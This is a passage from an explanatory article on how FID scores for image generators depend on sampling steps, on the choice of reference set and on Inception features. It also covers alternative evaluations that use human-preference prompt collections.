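The main direction ran mostly from cluttered scenes to simple ones with a single subject. At 15 steps, the generated images were already 0.58 standard deviations closer on average to the simple end than the COCO photographs were, and at 50 steps the gap was 0.69. A gap in the averages contributes to FID in proportion to its square, so this small increase raised its contribution by about 40%. The main direction accounted for two-thirds of the total rise in FID.

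The label "simple" describes the main direction only approximately. The direction built from simplicity alone accounted for about two-fifths of the rise, so the main direction probably includes other differences. DINOv2 features gave a similar result, and simplicity was again the main property of the largest direction.

The effect also depends on the reference set. Lee and Kim repeated the test on six sets of images, using captions suited to each. More steps moved the average features in a similar direction every time. For COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K (a set of captioned photographs), the features moved further from those of the real images and FID worsened. For two sets of faces, they moved closer and FID improved. FID barely changed for the sixth set, which was chosen for its attractive images.

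Lee and Pak's *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found that the trend also varied between the six sets with KID and with DINOv2 features, so Inception-v3 is not the only cause of the variation. The degree of feature clustering in each set explained 71% of the variation in the trend for FID, though six sets is a small sample for this conclusion.

No human judged the images in either study. ImageReward may give higher scores to simple pictures, in which case some of the apparent improvement in quality would reflect the same drift towards simple pictures that worsened FID.

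Lee and Kim also split the distance for a text-to-video model and for generated proteins. For the video model, I3D features gave frame appearance about twice the weight of flicker. For the proteins, unnaturally regular structure accounted for two-thirds of the distance.

### How much a mismatch with the reference explains

FID's defenders can reply that it measures how well generated images match a reference set, so a generator that makes attractive but atypical images should score worse. If the kitchens in COCO are crowded and the generated ones are tidy, the worse score is correct, even if people like the result.

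This defence explains the effect of sampling steps well, since most of the rise in FID came from a measurable drift away from COCO. It also fits the guided version of DiT-XL/2, which had lost more than half of its within-class variety. Guidance probably explains much of the negative correlation that Kirstain and colleagues found, although they did not measure the mismatch separately.

Faster versions of SDXL, trained to generate images in fewer steps, may be another example. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) reports that all the faster versions it tested had a worse FID than the original, and suggests reduced variety as the likely cause. The paper also computes FID on a 299-pixel square cut from the centre of each image, which preserves the fine detail that shrinking removes. Its own fast model scored better than the original on this measure. Both results can be right because the standard FID mainly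 reflects the variety and overall content of the images, while the cropped version mainly reflects their detail.

The defence does not explain the results on GANs and diffusion models. Stein and colleagues asked people whether images were real, not whether they were attractive, and took the real photographs from the same training sets that served as the FID reference. A generated bedroom that people mistake for one of those photographs is therefore likely to be typical of the reference set.

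The DINOv2 distance uses the same reference images and formula as FID. If the diffusion models had matched the reference images poorly in general, their DINOv2 distances should also have been worse than the GANs', but on ImageNet and bedrooms they were mostly better. The diffusion models' worse FIDs in these comparisons are therefore mainly due to the Inception features.

The defence also doesn't cover the COCO photographs that Jayasumana and colleagues damaged, where FID improved over the first few levels of damage. Those photographs were the reference images, and replacing parts of them at random could not make them more typical.

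### Current reporting practice

FID is still common in research on ImageNet generators. Razafindralambo and colleagues call it the most popular automatic measure, and note that such measures give a reproducible baseline when a large human study is impractical. Yang and colleagues argue that FID no longer usefully indicates the quality of the best generators, which score better than real photographs even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

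ImageNet suits FID in one respect, because the training photographs define what the model should produce. Text-to-image models have no such natural reference. Typical COCO captions describe men standing in a kitchen or a woman cutting a cake, while users of the Pick-a-Pic application asked for a panda as a mad scientist and a ninja teddy bear.

Recent academic work on these models can instead use collections of prompts and human preferences. *FestDPO* (2026), which trains fast generators on preference data, evaluates them on prompts from three collections. The first is an enlarged version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 image pairs. The second, HPSv2, has about 798,000 human choices and a separate set of 3,200 test prompts in four styles, including animation and concept art. The third, Parti-Prompts, has 1,632 prompts, each labelled with its subject and with what makes it difficult. Companies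 that sell image and video generators may evaluate them differently.
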